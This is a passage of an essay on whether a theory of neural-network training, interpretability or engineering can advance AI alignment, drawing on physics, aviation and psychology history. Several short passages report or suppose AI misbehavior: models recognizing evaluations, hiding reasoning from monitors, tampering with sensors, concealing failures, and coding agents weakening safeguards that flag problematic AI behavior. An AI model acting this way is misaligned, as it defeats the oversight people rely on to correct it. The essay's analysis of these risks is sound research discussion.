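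The fourth line is the best evidence that the theory is useful, because developers can use it to save money. But the derivation applies to infinite width and does not fully explain why the rule works so well at ordinary widths. The fifth line is less secure. Many studies find that large models develop similar internal representations, but Simon and colleagues note a 2026 result that the finding depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity.

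They want the finished theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. They call a theory fundamental if it starts from the basic description of training, and humble if it states where it stops working. A comprehensive theory would cover the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights together. Its uses would include better tools for choosing data and firmer foundations for AI safety. None of the seven aims requires the theory to describe how a model will respond to a particular prompt.

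### A worked example: the edge of stability

A regularity in sharpness shows what learning mechanics can do. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss at the model's current weights, in the direction where it curves most.

Imagine a single weight at distance *x* from the bottom of a valley with sharpness *s*:

*L* = ½*sx*²

The slope is *sx*, so a training step with learning rate *η* moves the weight to

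*x* − *ηsx* = (1 − *ηs*)*x*

If *s* is less than 2/*η*, the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and the weight gets closer to the bottom with each step. If *s* is greater than 2/*η*, every step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on sharpness is 20. At a sharpness of 15, the distance to the bottom halves with each step, but at 25 it grows by half.

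In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that training can still succeed after sharpness passes the limit. They trained three kinds of network to classify small photographs, using the whole data set for every step. Sharpness rose to about 2/*η* and then stayed at or just above that value, while the loss kept falling over the long run. When they lowered the learning rate, sharpness settled at a correspondingly higher level. They called this regime the edge of stability.

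Later theorists explained the plateau. The curvature of a real valley changes from place to place, so weights bouncing from side to side are also pushed along the valley toward flatter ground. Sharpness falls, the bouncing dies down, and sharpness can rise again. Alex Damian and colleagues derived this self-correction in 2022. A 2025 theory built on their work predicts the path of the weights, and its predictions closely match experiments.

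For this kind of training, the plateau is an explained law, the fourth of the four grades, but the rise before it is not. Theorists have proved that the rise happens in deep linear networks, but they cannot yet explain it quantitatively in realistic ones. Developers of language models compute each step from a small sample of the data and use optimizers that adapt the step for each weight. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not yet fully cover these methods.

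### From training to behavior

Measuring sharpness doesn't directly show whether a model is honest. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics is the level of study "farthest from model psychology", and that research on internal mechanisms lies between the two. One reason for this distance is that meaning is hard to put into equations. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by the pixels of a photograph, so people train networks to do it.

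Still, a theory of training can explain at least one behavior, since theorists have derived the reversal curse for a simplified model. The proof was possible because the behavior depends on word order, which is easy to state mathematically. Flattery and deception depend on what the words mean and on the situation, so a similar proof would first need a measurable stand-in for these behaviors.

Fine-tuning offers a possible route. Let *f*(*x*) be a number that summarizes a model's response to prompt *x*, such as how strongly it favors a harmful answer over a harmless one. A small training step on *x* changes the response to another prompt *x*′ by about

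Δ*f*(*x*′) ≈ −*η* *g* *K*(*x*′, *x*), where *K*(*x*′, *x*) = ∇*f*(*x*′) · ∇*f*(*x*)

Here *g* is how fast the loss on *x* changes with *f*(*x*). The quantity *K*, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the responses to *x* and *x*′ depend on the same weights in the same way. If *K* is zero, training on *x* does not change the response to *x*′, and if *K* is large and positive, the two responses move together.

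The formula stays accurate over many steps only if *K* hardly changes during training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that this is nearly true when developers fine-tune language models. If so, a researcher could calculate, before training a model on insecure code, which unrelated questions it will answer worse afterward. The distance that Li and colleagues measured between prompts and training data is a cruder version of the same idea. Emergent misalignment might involve changes too large for the approximation, and the researcher would still have to choose which questions to check. But the calculation would connect the theory of training to a behavior that matters for safety, and experiments could clearly show whether its predictions were wrong.

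Another difficulty is that learning mechanics aims to predict the average case accurately, while safety often depends on the worst case. A theory that predicts averages can also cover rare events. Physicists, for example, can derive the size of rare fluctuations in a gas from the same theory that gives its average pressure. Doing this for language models would take a theory of how responses vary across prompts, including prompts designed to cause trouble.

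### Are networks too complex for theory?

Skeptics can point to billions of interacting weights, training data that nobody has fully described, and results that change with the random seed. They can add that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one.

Biderman and colleagues answer that thermodynamics and genetics deal successfully with systems full of chance. Simon and colleagues add that large trained networks are recent, that major sciences usually took decades to develop, and that a theory of one part of training can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole. The comparison with thermodynamics is weak in one respect, though, because weights are not interchangeable like the molecules of a gas. A physicist can ignore which molecule is where, but training gives different weights different functions, and a dangerous behavior might depend on a few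 of them.

Networks may be more orderly inside than skeptics assume. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that when a neuron, one of the simple units in a network's layers, responds to several things, those things are mostly related. As one neuron developed, for example, it responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself". Researchers had long thought that most neurons respond to unrelated things. In a famous case, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata and his colleagues at the company Goodfire estimate that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7 percent of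 neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* with evidence that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they fire. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9 percent, but cautions that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures.

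Cammarata himself calls his view a working hypothesis, and the 90 percent figure depends on what one counts as a single job. More generally, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. The result came from failing to correct for making many comparisons at once. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on new text is already better supported than one that only sounds plausible.

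Even a complete dictionary of neurons would be closer to anatomy than to a theory. It would list the parts, but researchers would still need to explain why training produces them and predict what they will do together in a new situation.

### Does alignment lack the right concepts?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the field is mostly studying the wrong problems. His 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* compares it to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. Wentworth had hoped the field would acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster, but he now calls that hope "basically dead".

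His explanation is a selection effect. Suppose Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she realizes she is getting nowhere and leaves for another subject. Bob picks an easier problem, produces some small results, and gets more funding. The field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not their results matter.

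Wentworth adds that people flinch from hard problems as soon as they see them. For example, if an AI can tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, they may not notice a failure, learn from it or train the AI to avoid it. A newcomer has no idea where to start on this problem and turns to something easier. Wentworth would instead recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics PhD and let them form a mostly separate community.

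The history of electricity partly supports him. Early collectors gathered whichever facts were easiest to find, and Coulomb needed an idea of what he was looking for before he could build an instrument to measure it. Similarly, benchmarks that score a model's answers will not by themselves define what it means for the model to know something.

But in the same history, Dufay rubbed every material he could get and arrived at the concept of two electricities. Induction heads came partly from the simple observation that models copy names from their context. So easy work can sometimes supply concepts. Wentworth assumes that most alignment research is misdirected, and admits that the easy problems could in principle be the right ones. His evidence for physicists is also weaker than he suggests. He says that they immediately see ways to start on the hard problems and that many are making progress,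 but Bob also feels he is making progress.

The sensor problem remains his strongest example. Dufay could detect the charge on gold leaf from how the leaf moved, but if a model can hide what it is doing, further experiments on its visible behavior may never reveal the missing concept.

### Is engineering enough?

Others think AI needs no deeper theory, because experiments, benchmarks and fixes keep producing better systems. They can point to the Wright brothers, who measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and used tables of the results to build an airplane, well before theorists could fully explain how it flew.

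Biderman and colleagues reply that such success is fragile, because people without a theory cannot anticipate failures or know whether a fix will work at the next scale. Their example is Google Photos, which labeled Black people as apes. After years without a proper solution, Google stopped the software from recognizing primates at all.

That fix did stop the offensive labels, and few customers needed the app to find gorillas. Removing an ability is much harder when it is the reason people use the system. If a coding agent sometimes breaks into other computers, its developers can't just remove its ability to write code. Trial and error also works only if people notice failures and can recover from them. Early aviators could see a crash and change the next design, but developers may not get that chance if a model conceals a failure or causes a catastrophe.

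A newer version of the argument is that AI systems can do the research themselves. Biderman and colleagues worry that this would produce better models faster without producing understanding. The worry is justified if the systems deliver only a training recipe that scores well, but if they deliver a derivation and its predictions, people can check both, even though an AI found them.

### Tools that pay off sooner

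Some researchers who once hoped to explain networks completely now want tools that help with safety sooner. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to what he calls pragmatic interpretability. The team tries to solve safety problems directly and measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for problems that researchers cannot yet test.

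In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced him. The model could often detect that it was being tested for misalignment. Researchers at Anthropic suppressed this recognition using a simple difference between the model's internal activity on two sets of prompts, without needing to know the circuits involved.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change, and now favors work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason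 is that models have misbehaved on real computer systems, and people need to find out why. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

This is a strong case for building monitors now, and Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term measures are often necessary. They object to relying on such measures alone, because a monitor can catch a bad behavior without showing how to train a model that lacks it. They disagree with Lindsey less than it seems, since his team still does basic research on how models generalize and wants to anticipate how training will affect alignment, which is the first of the three abilities Biderman and colleagues list.

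The pragmatic approach is most vulnerable when models change, because a tool that works for unknown reasons may stop working on the next model without any sign that it has. These teams may also have turned away from the ambitious program too early. If neurons are as orderly as Cammarata's findings lead him to think, the program may take less work than it seemed to at the time.

### Results that would count against each view

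These disagreements are partly about how to spend money and time, but each view also depends on claims that evidence could undermine.

| View | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A physics of training can lead to laws of behavior. | Even with the weights and the fine-tuning data, researchers cannot calculate which other prompts fine-tuning will affect any better than simple guesses do. |
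| Real networks approximate infinite ones, as much of learning mechanics assumes. | Finite size turns out to give a general benefit that nothing else can provide, a test that Simon and colleagues propose themselves. |
| Networks are too complex for theory. | A theory correctly predicts a new kind of behavior in a large model before anyone trains it. |
| Easy empirical work will not supply the concepts that alignment lacks. | Ordinary experiments on current models lead to a method that detects sensor tampering even when the model tries to hide it. |
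| Engineering is enough. | Fixes that pass every available test keep failing in new situations, and a theory identifies those failures in advance. |
| Interpretability should focus on tools that work soon. | Monitors repeatedly miss misbehavior in new models that a detailed account of the mechanism would have caught. |

Some of this evidence exists on a small scale. Turnbull and Simon correctly predicted that removing one statistical feature from the training tasks would delay memorization in a 12-layer Transformer. This is evidence against the claim that no theory of networks is possible, but commercial language models may still be too complex for one. The case against relying on engineering is half supported, because safety training is brittle but no theory yet identifies its failures in advance. Wentworth's view is the hardest to test soon, because a lack of progress on the hard problems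 could mean either that the field is neglecting them or that they are hard.

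## What would speed theory-building in alignment

Researchers run more experiments on language models every month, but more results do not by themselves produce a theory. Early researchers in aeronautics and experimental psychology both took many measurements, and only those in aeronautics soon developed a theory from them.

### Two fields that collected measurements

In 1901 the Wright brothers' new glider produced a third of the lift they had calculated, according to NASA. Their formula was

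*L* = *k* *S* *V*² *C*

where *L* is the lift, *S* the area of the wing, *V* the speed of the air, *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* a constant for the pressure of air. The accepted value of *k* was 0.005, for pounds, square feet and miles per hour. It came from the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that nobody had seriously questioned it for almost 150 years. The values of *C* came from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal.

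The brothers calculated from their flights that *k* should be about 0.0033, close to the modern value of 0.00326. Correcting *k* accounts for about half of the missing lift. They suspected Lilienthal's tables too, so they built a wind tunnel, where they tested more than 200 wing shapes and studied about 45 in depth (*The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*). One of their instruments balanced the lift of a small wing against the drag of a flat plate in the same stream of air. Both forces are proportional to *k* and *V*², which cancel out, so the brothers could measure *C* even if their value for *k* was wrong. To their surprise, Lilienthal's figures were correct, but they had applied them to a wing of a different shape from his.

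The tests led to the much better glider of 1902, but a table covers only the shapes that someone has tested. In 1918 the German physicist Ludwig Prandtl published a theory of wings. It implies that producing lift costs a wing a certain amount of drag, which at best is

*C*²/(π × aspect ratio)

in the same units as *C*. The aspect ratio is the wing's length divided by its width. The Wrights had already learned from their measurements that long, narrow wings do better, and had roughly doubled the aspect ratio between 1901 and 1902. Prandtl's formula shows why this helped, since doubling the ratio halves this part of the drag, and it also applies to wings that nobody has built. He did not derive it from the Wrights' tables. Simon and colleagues describe a looser connection, in which working airplanes helped motivate the theory.

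In 1973 the computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell commented on a set of conference papers by leading experimental psychologists in an essay called *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*. He admired every paper but doubted that together they were leading to a theory. He listed 59 effects that psychologists were studying and about two dozen either-or questions that guided their experiments, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. These questions were rarely settled. Newell expected thirty more years of the same work to produce another hundred effects and more questions. He wanted psychologists to build complete models of how a person does a task, and a single model that could do many tasks.

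The complaint has returned in recent debates about a "theory crisis" in psychology. Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky argued in 2019 that many theories are so loosely connected to their predictions that a failed experiment does not count against them. Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann (2021) attributed the crisis to a shortage of robust effects, doubtful measures, and the difficulty of establishing causes in people. They therefore recommended more work on effects and concepts before more theorizing.

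The Wrights put all their numbers into one formula, so a wrong number showed up as less lift than predicted. Each effect on Newell's list had its own task and measure, so an error in one did not affect the others. Apart from scaling laws, research on language models looks more like Newell's list. It also has its own either-or questions, such as whether models reason or only match patterns.

### Model families with saved histories

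To study how a behavior develops, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained them all on text in the same order and published 154 checkpoints for each. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes checkpoints for its OLMo models, and for Olmo 3, released in November 2025, it included checkpoints from post-training.

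These families have already produced useful findings. Researchers relied on Pythia's checkpoints to find that induction heads form long before function-vector heads. Biderman and colleagues, some of whom built Pythia, report that a circuit's general method stays fairly constant across checkpoints and sizes, while the neurons involved keep changing. A claim that a certain neuron in layer 8 detects indirect objects is therefore too specific to belong in a theory. Biderman and colleagues also describe neurons in image networks that respond to a single kind of object. These neurons turned out to harm the network's performance, which was puzzling because they had looked like an ideal starting point for explaining it. A study of training solved the puzzle by showing that the neurons were left over from an early phase.

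Repeated runs with different random seeds are rarer because they take more compute. In 2025 a follow-up to Pythia added nine seeds for each of five small sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Most of these runs developed alike, but a few went off course, which a researcher with a single run could not have noticed. By the usual estimate of 6*ND* operations, nine extra runs at 410 million parameters take less than a third of the compute of one run at 12 billion. Repeating runs at the larger size would take far more, so nobody trains those models twice, even though they are the ones for which people most want to know how much depends on luck.

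Access also shapes what people study. Raffel (2023), in *A New Alchemy*, observed that researchers increasingly took a model's architecture and training as given and looked for prompts that would get it to do a task. He suggested that this was partly because many of the best models were available only through a company's interface. Open model families such as Pythia can counteract this, but mainly for behavior that small models show, which excludes questions like how a team of capable agents hides a mistake.

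### Predictions on record

The Pythia paper predicted that models would be more likely to memorize text they saw late in training, because each new batch of text would partly overwrite what a model had learned earlier. It counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. The memorized passages turned out to be spread evenly over the training run, which was evidence against the prediction.

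In 2024 Pietro Lesci and colleagues tried a method from economics called difference-in-differences. A model's loss on a passage falls after training on it, but it would have fallen somewhat anyway, because the model is improving at everything. They therefore subtracted the improvement on text that the model had not yet seen. With invented numbers:

| | Loss before | Loss after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
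| Text the model has just trained on | 3.00 | 2.90 | 0.10 |
| Text it has not yet reached | 3.00 | 2.94 | 0.06 |
| Effect of having seen the text | | | 0.04 |

With this finer measure, the order of the text did matter. Another team later confirmed it by a different route.

Biderman and colleagues cite this as a model of good practice, since the researchers stated the hypothesis first, gave a causal reason for it, and responded to a null result by improving the method. The last step is risky, because people who improve their methods only when they dislike the answer will eventually confirm almost anything. This case is more convincing because separate teams used different methods, and because there was a good reason for the first test to miss the effect. It measured exact reproduction, which is an all-or-nothing score, like the exact-match scores that made abilities seem to appear suddenly.

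The confirmed prediction is also incomplete. Other studies found that models absorb text most readily when they are 10 to 20 percent of the way through training, although they have more unused capacity before that. An early model may have room for a passage but lack the linguistic skill to store it. A theory would have to combine capacity, linguistic skill and recency, and none does yet.

Psychology offers some evidence on what happens when researchers commit to a plan in advance. Some journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 such papers with 152 ordinary ones. They found support for the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of those accepted in advance. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

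Recording predictions in advance takes little effort. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish a predicted range for how often the model will misbehave in a particular way on prompts chosen by outsiders. If this would reveal trade secrets, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the prediction first and the text later. The bigger drawback is the embarrassment of being wrong. A prediction that doesn't come from a theory also tests only the forecaster's judgment, so this practice helps most with ideas that are already precise enough to be proven wrong.

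### Experiments that rule something out

In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt argued that some fields, such as molecular biology and particle physics, move much faster than others because of their method. He wrote that researchers in these fields routinely list several hypotheses, design an experiment that would exclude at least one of them whatever the outcome, run it, and repeat the procedure with the remaining hypotheses.

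Newell's essay reads like a reply, because psychologists had been asking either-or questions for years and ruling out very little. One such question was whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. In 1966 Saul Sternberg had people memorize a short list of digits and then say whether a given digit was on it. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, which suggested that people check one item at a time. James Townsend then showed that searching all the items at once produces the same pattern if the items slow one another down by sharing a limited capacity, which meant that Sternberg's result was compatible with both hypotheses.

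Platt's procedure works only if each hypothesis makes a definite prediction that its supporters can't adjust afterward. His evidence for the procedure was a handful of success stories, and he didn't count the fields that tried it and stalled.

Researchers who have a model's weights can avoid Townsend's problem, because they can inspect and disrupt the intermediate steps instead of inferring the method from timing. The rival explanations of emergent misalignment are good candidates for this kind of test, since each side already has an intervention that the other could run on its own models. The main difficulty is cooperation, because the two camps have to agree on models, data and measures, and on what results each would accept as refuting its explanation. Neuroscientists who support two leading theories of consciousness did this in a joint experiment with 256 participants, published in 2025.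 The results contradicted predictions of both theories, but neither side abandoned its own. The experiment still produced a public list of failed predictions, which is more than most such disputes produce.

### Changing what a model learns from

Comparing finished models can show that a behavior goes along with a kind of training data, and training models on different data can show that the data cause it. Biderman and colleagues cite work on how models learn to turn statements into questions. An English speaker turns "The cat that is sleeping is gray" into "Is the cat that is sleeping gray?" by moving the main verb to the front. A model might instead learn a shortcut and move the first "is". Whether a model learned the main-verb rule or the shortcut depended on the mix of sentences in its training data.

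In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI's DataDecide project systematically tested how well small models predict which training data will work best for larger ones. It trained models of up to a billion parameters on 25 collections of text, with three seeds each. When researchers compared two collections using only models with 150 million parameters, they correctly predicted which would produce the better billion-parameter model about 80 percent of the time. Small experiments can therefore guide choices about larger models, at least for ordinary benchmarks and a modest increase in size.

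The method can also keep a model from learning dangerous information. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not lose unrelated abilities, and they gained little knowledge of the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text. Safety training added afterward usually breaks down much sooner. But the models could still use such information when it appeared in a prompt. Knowledge is also easier to locate in a training set than a tendency such as deception, which researchers could filter out only if they knew which documents teach it.

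Even the question of which documents are responsible for a model's behavior is ambiguous. It can mean how a model would typically differ if developers removed a document, reshuffled the rest and trained again, or how the document affected this particular model, given the order of its training data. A document near the end of the run may matter a lot in the second sense and hardly at all in the first. According to Biderman and colleagues, researchers often confuse the two. Researchers can clear up this confusion without training a model, whereas every new data set requires a new training run.

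### Credit for checking and connecting

In 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy in a prize speech at a major conference. Raffel remembers that the speech made a deep impression but didn't really change what people did. Appeals to rigor rarely work while jobs and reputations depend on new results.

They also depend on many results. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv, where most AI research first appears, roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes part of the increase to AI tools and adds that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests, more than one for every five papers. With moderators seeing more thin papers on narrow points, arXiv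 limited each submitter to two new papers a month from October 1, 2026. The cap does not limit the number of submitters, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to about 42,000 that month.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of the scientific record to how much time volunteer moderators can spare rather than to how much science people are doing. This is a fair criticism of how the cap works, but readers' time is limited too, and a theory requires someone to notice that two results are related. The cap may also discourage useful papers such as replications, since a replication uses up one of the two places just as a new finding does.

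Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review at a journal or conference, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). The Decoder reports that arXiv made the change because many submitted reviews were little more than an "annotated bibliography" and had become easy to produce with AI. The rule probably removes more bad reviews than good ones, but it also delays the good ones, which slows synthesis in a field where a model may be obsolete within months.

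Good papers that reconcile conflicting results are valuable. For about two years there were two conflicting rules for dividing compute between model size and data, and the papers that reconciled them did more for the field than another fitted curve would have. The idea that networks learn simple things first needs similar work. One group defines "simple" by frequency, so that smooth functions come before wiggly ones, and another defines it by statistics, so that averages come before correlations. Biderman and colleagues ask whether the two orderings are special cases of one tendency, and whether either could have predicted the odd observation that OpenFold, a model of protein structure, seems to learn the three dimensions of space one after another.

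Replication alone would not be enough to build theory. A large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015 and found a statistically significant effect in 36 percent of the repetitions, compared with 97 percent of the originals. Psychologists learned which effects to doubt, but not how the surviving ones fit together. Conferences could ask for replications that change one condition at a time, which would show where an effect stops, and reward literature reviews that end in a prediction. Someone would have to judge whether papers meet these standards, and skilled reviewers are already scarce.

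### When AI systems do the research

AI systems are taking over part of this labor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) tracks the tasks that its researchers hand to coding agents. In October, the agents finished an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. Success was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the increase may not be due to greater ability alone.

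AI's results in mathematics are more direct evidence of what it can do for theory. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer has checked the proof. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Deriving a scaling exponent from stated assumptions is the same kind of work and usually much easier.

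Derivation has therefore probably become easier than finding good concepts and measures. It may never have been the hard part. Once Newton had the concepts of force and mass, deriving Kepler's third law for a circular orbit took a few lines. The Wrights could not have discovered through algebra that Smeaton's constant was wrong. The famous problems in mathematics also came with an exact statement and a way to check an answer, but there is no exact statement of what it means for a model to be honest. In a September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that people still decided which ideas to pursue. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

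This division of labor may not last, because agents could search for concepts too. They can try thousands of candidate measures and score each by how well it predicts the behavior of new models. This search would tend to find measures that predict well, but it wouldn't show that they measure what people care about, which is the problem of construct validity again.

If AI makes theories easy to derive, that also changes what counts as evidence. If each theory has a 5 percent chance of matching a known exponent by luck and agents derive a hundred theories, about five will match. Agreement with old data then means very little, so writing predictions down before new data come in becomes more important as AI gets better at theory.

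### Understanding a theory that people did not find

A proof can be correct without anyone seeing why the result is true. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any map. The program checked nearly 2,000 cases, and many mathematicians accepted the result but felt they had learned little from it. If AI systems produced a theory of model behavior that was correct but that no one understood, people could rely on it without being able to tell when its assumptions had stopped holding.

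A recent case suggests that people can recover some understanding if they put in the work. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for a classic network problem. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've Been Drinking Wine in My Kitchen* (2026), they credited an OpenAI model with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Three experts could do this for one paper, but there are probably too few experts to do it for thousands.

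Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do, which would make human theorists unnecessary. They answer that theory is already useful, that AI working alone is unlikely to solve the subject suddenly, and that people will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems. The second answer looked more secure in April 2026, when they gave it, than it did after September. The third has become stronger, because in October OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. If agents like these supply the theory behind the next safeguards, someone other than the agents will need to understand it.

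### Could a science of AI make things worse?

All of these measures assume that a theory would be good for safety, which the alignment researcher Nate Soares disputes. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he expects that anyone who could see in detail how a language model works would find a mess of hacks and coincidences. He argues that the knowledge needed to untangle the mess and give the model the right goals would also make it more capable, because a tangled system wastes effort and works against itself. He thinks it is easier to see that a model is doing something stupid than that it is aiming at the wrong thing, so the gains in capability would come first and alignment would always be catching up.

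The record so far partly supports him. The field's most successful theoretical results are scaling laws and the rule for transferring a learning rate from small models to large ones. Developers used both to build better models more cheaply.

One commenter on the essay used the Wright brothers as evidence against its argument. The commenter said the brothers did not solve control before working on performance, but tested gliders repeatedly, replaced bad data with their own, and quickly solved control once they had a glider good enough to practice on. Another commenter replied that the comparison fails because AI developers can get much further than the Wrights could without understanding what they are doing. The historical evidence is mixed. The brothers tested their idea for steering, twisting the wings, on a kite in 1899, two years before their wind tunnel experiments. But they needed the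 improved glider of 1902 to discover that they also needed a movable rudder.

The second commenter's point is also an argument against Soares. If developers can keep making models more capable by trial and error, as they have for years, a theory would add less to capability than he fears, and alignment would gain more from one because trial and error is dangerous there. The benefit to each also depends on the theory. A better account of the loss mainly helps people who train large models. An account of which other behaviors change when a developer fine-tunes a model on one task would help them too, but it would be most useful for avoiding harmful side effects. Researchers who take Soares's worry seriously could work on the second kind first.

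Soares argues that without a mature science, regulators won't be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. He says he would be persuaded that people understood their models if they could write by hand small programs that do part of what a trained model does, and could identify strange failures in advance instead of stumbling on them. Even then, he would expect the theory to fail the first time it mattered, as Newton's mechanics would fail for a probe sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. He would rather people stopped building more capable systems altogether. His fallback is to "make AI a science again," but only if something prevented people from using the science to race ahead.
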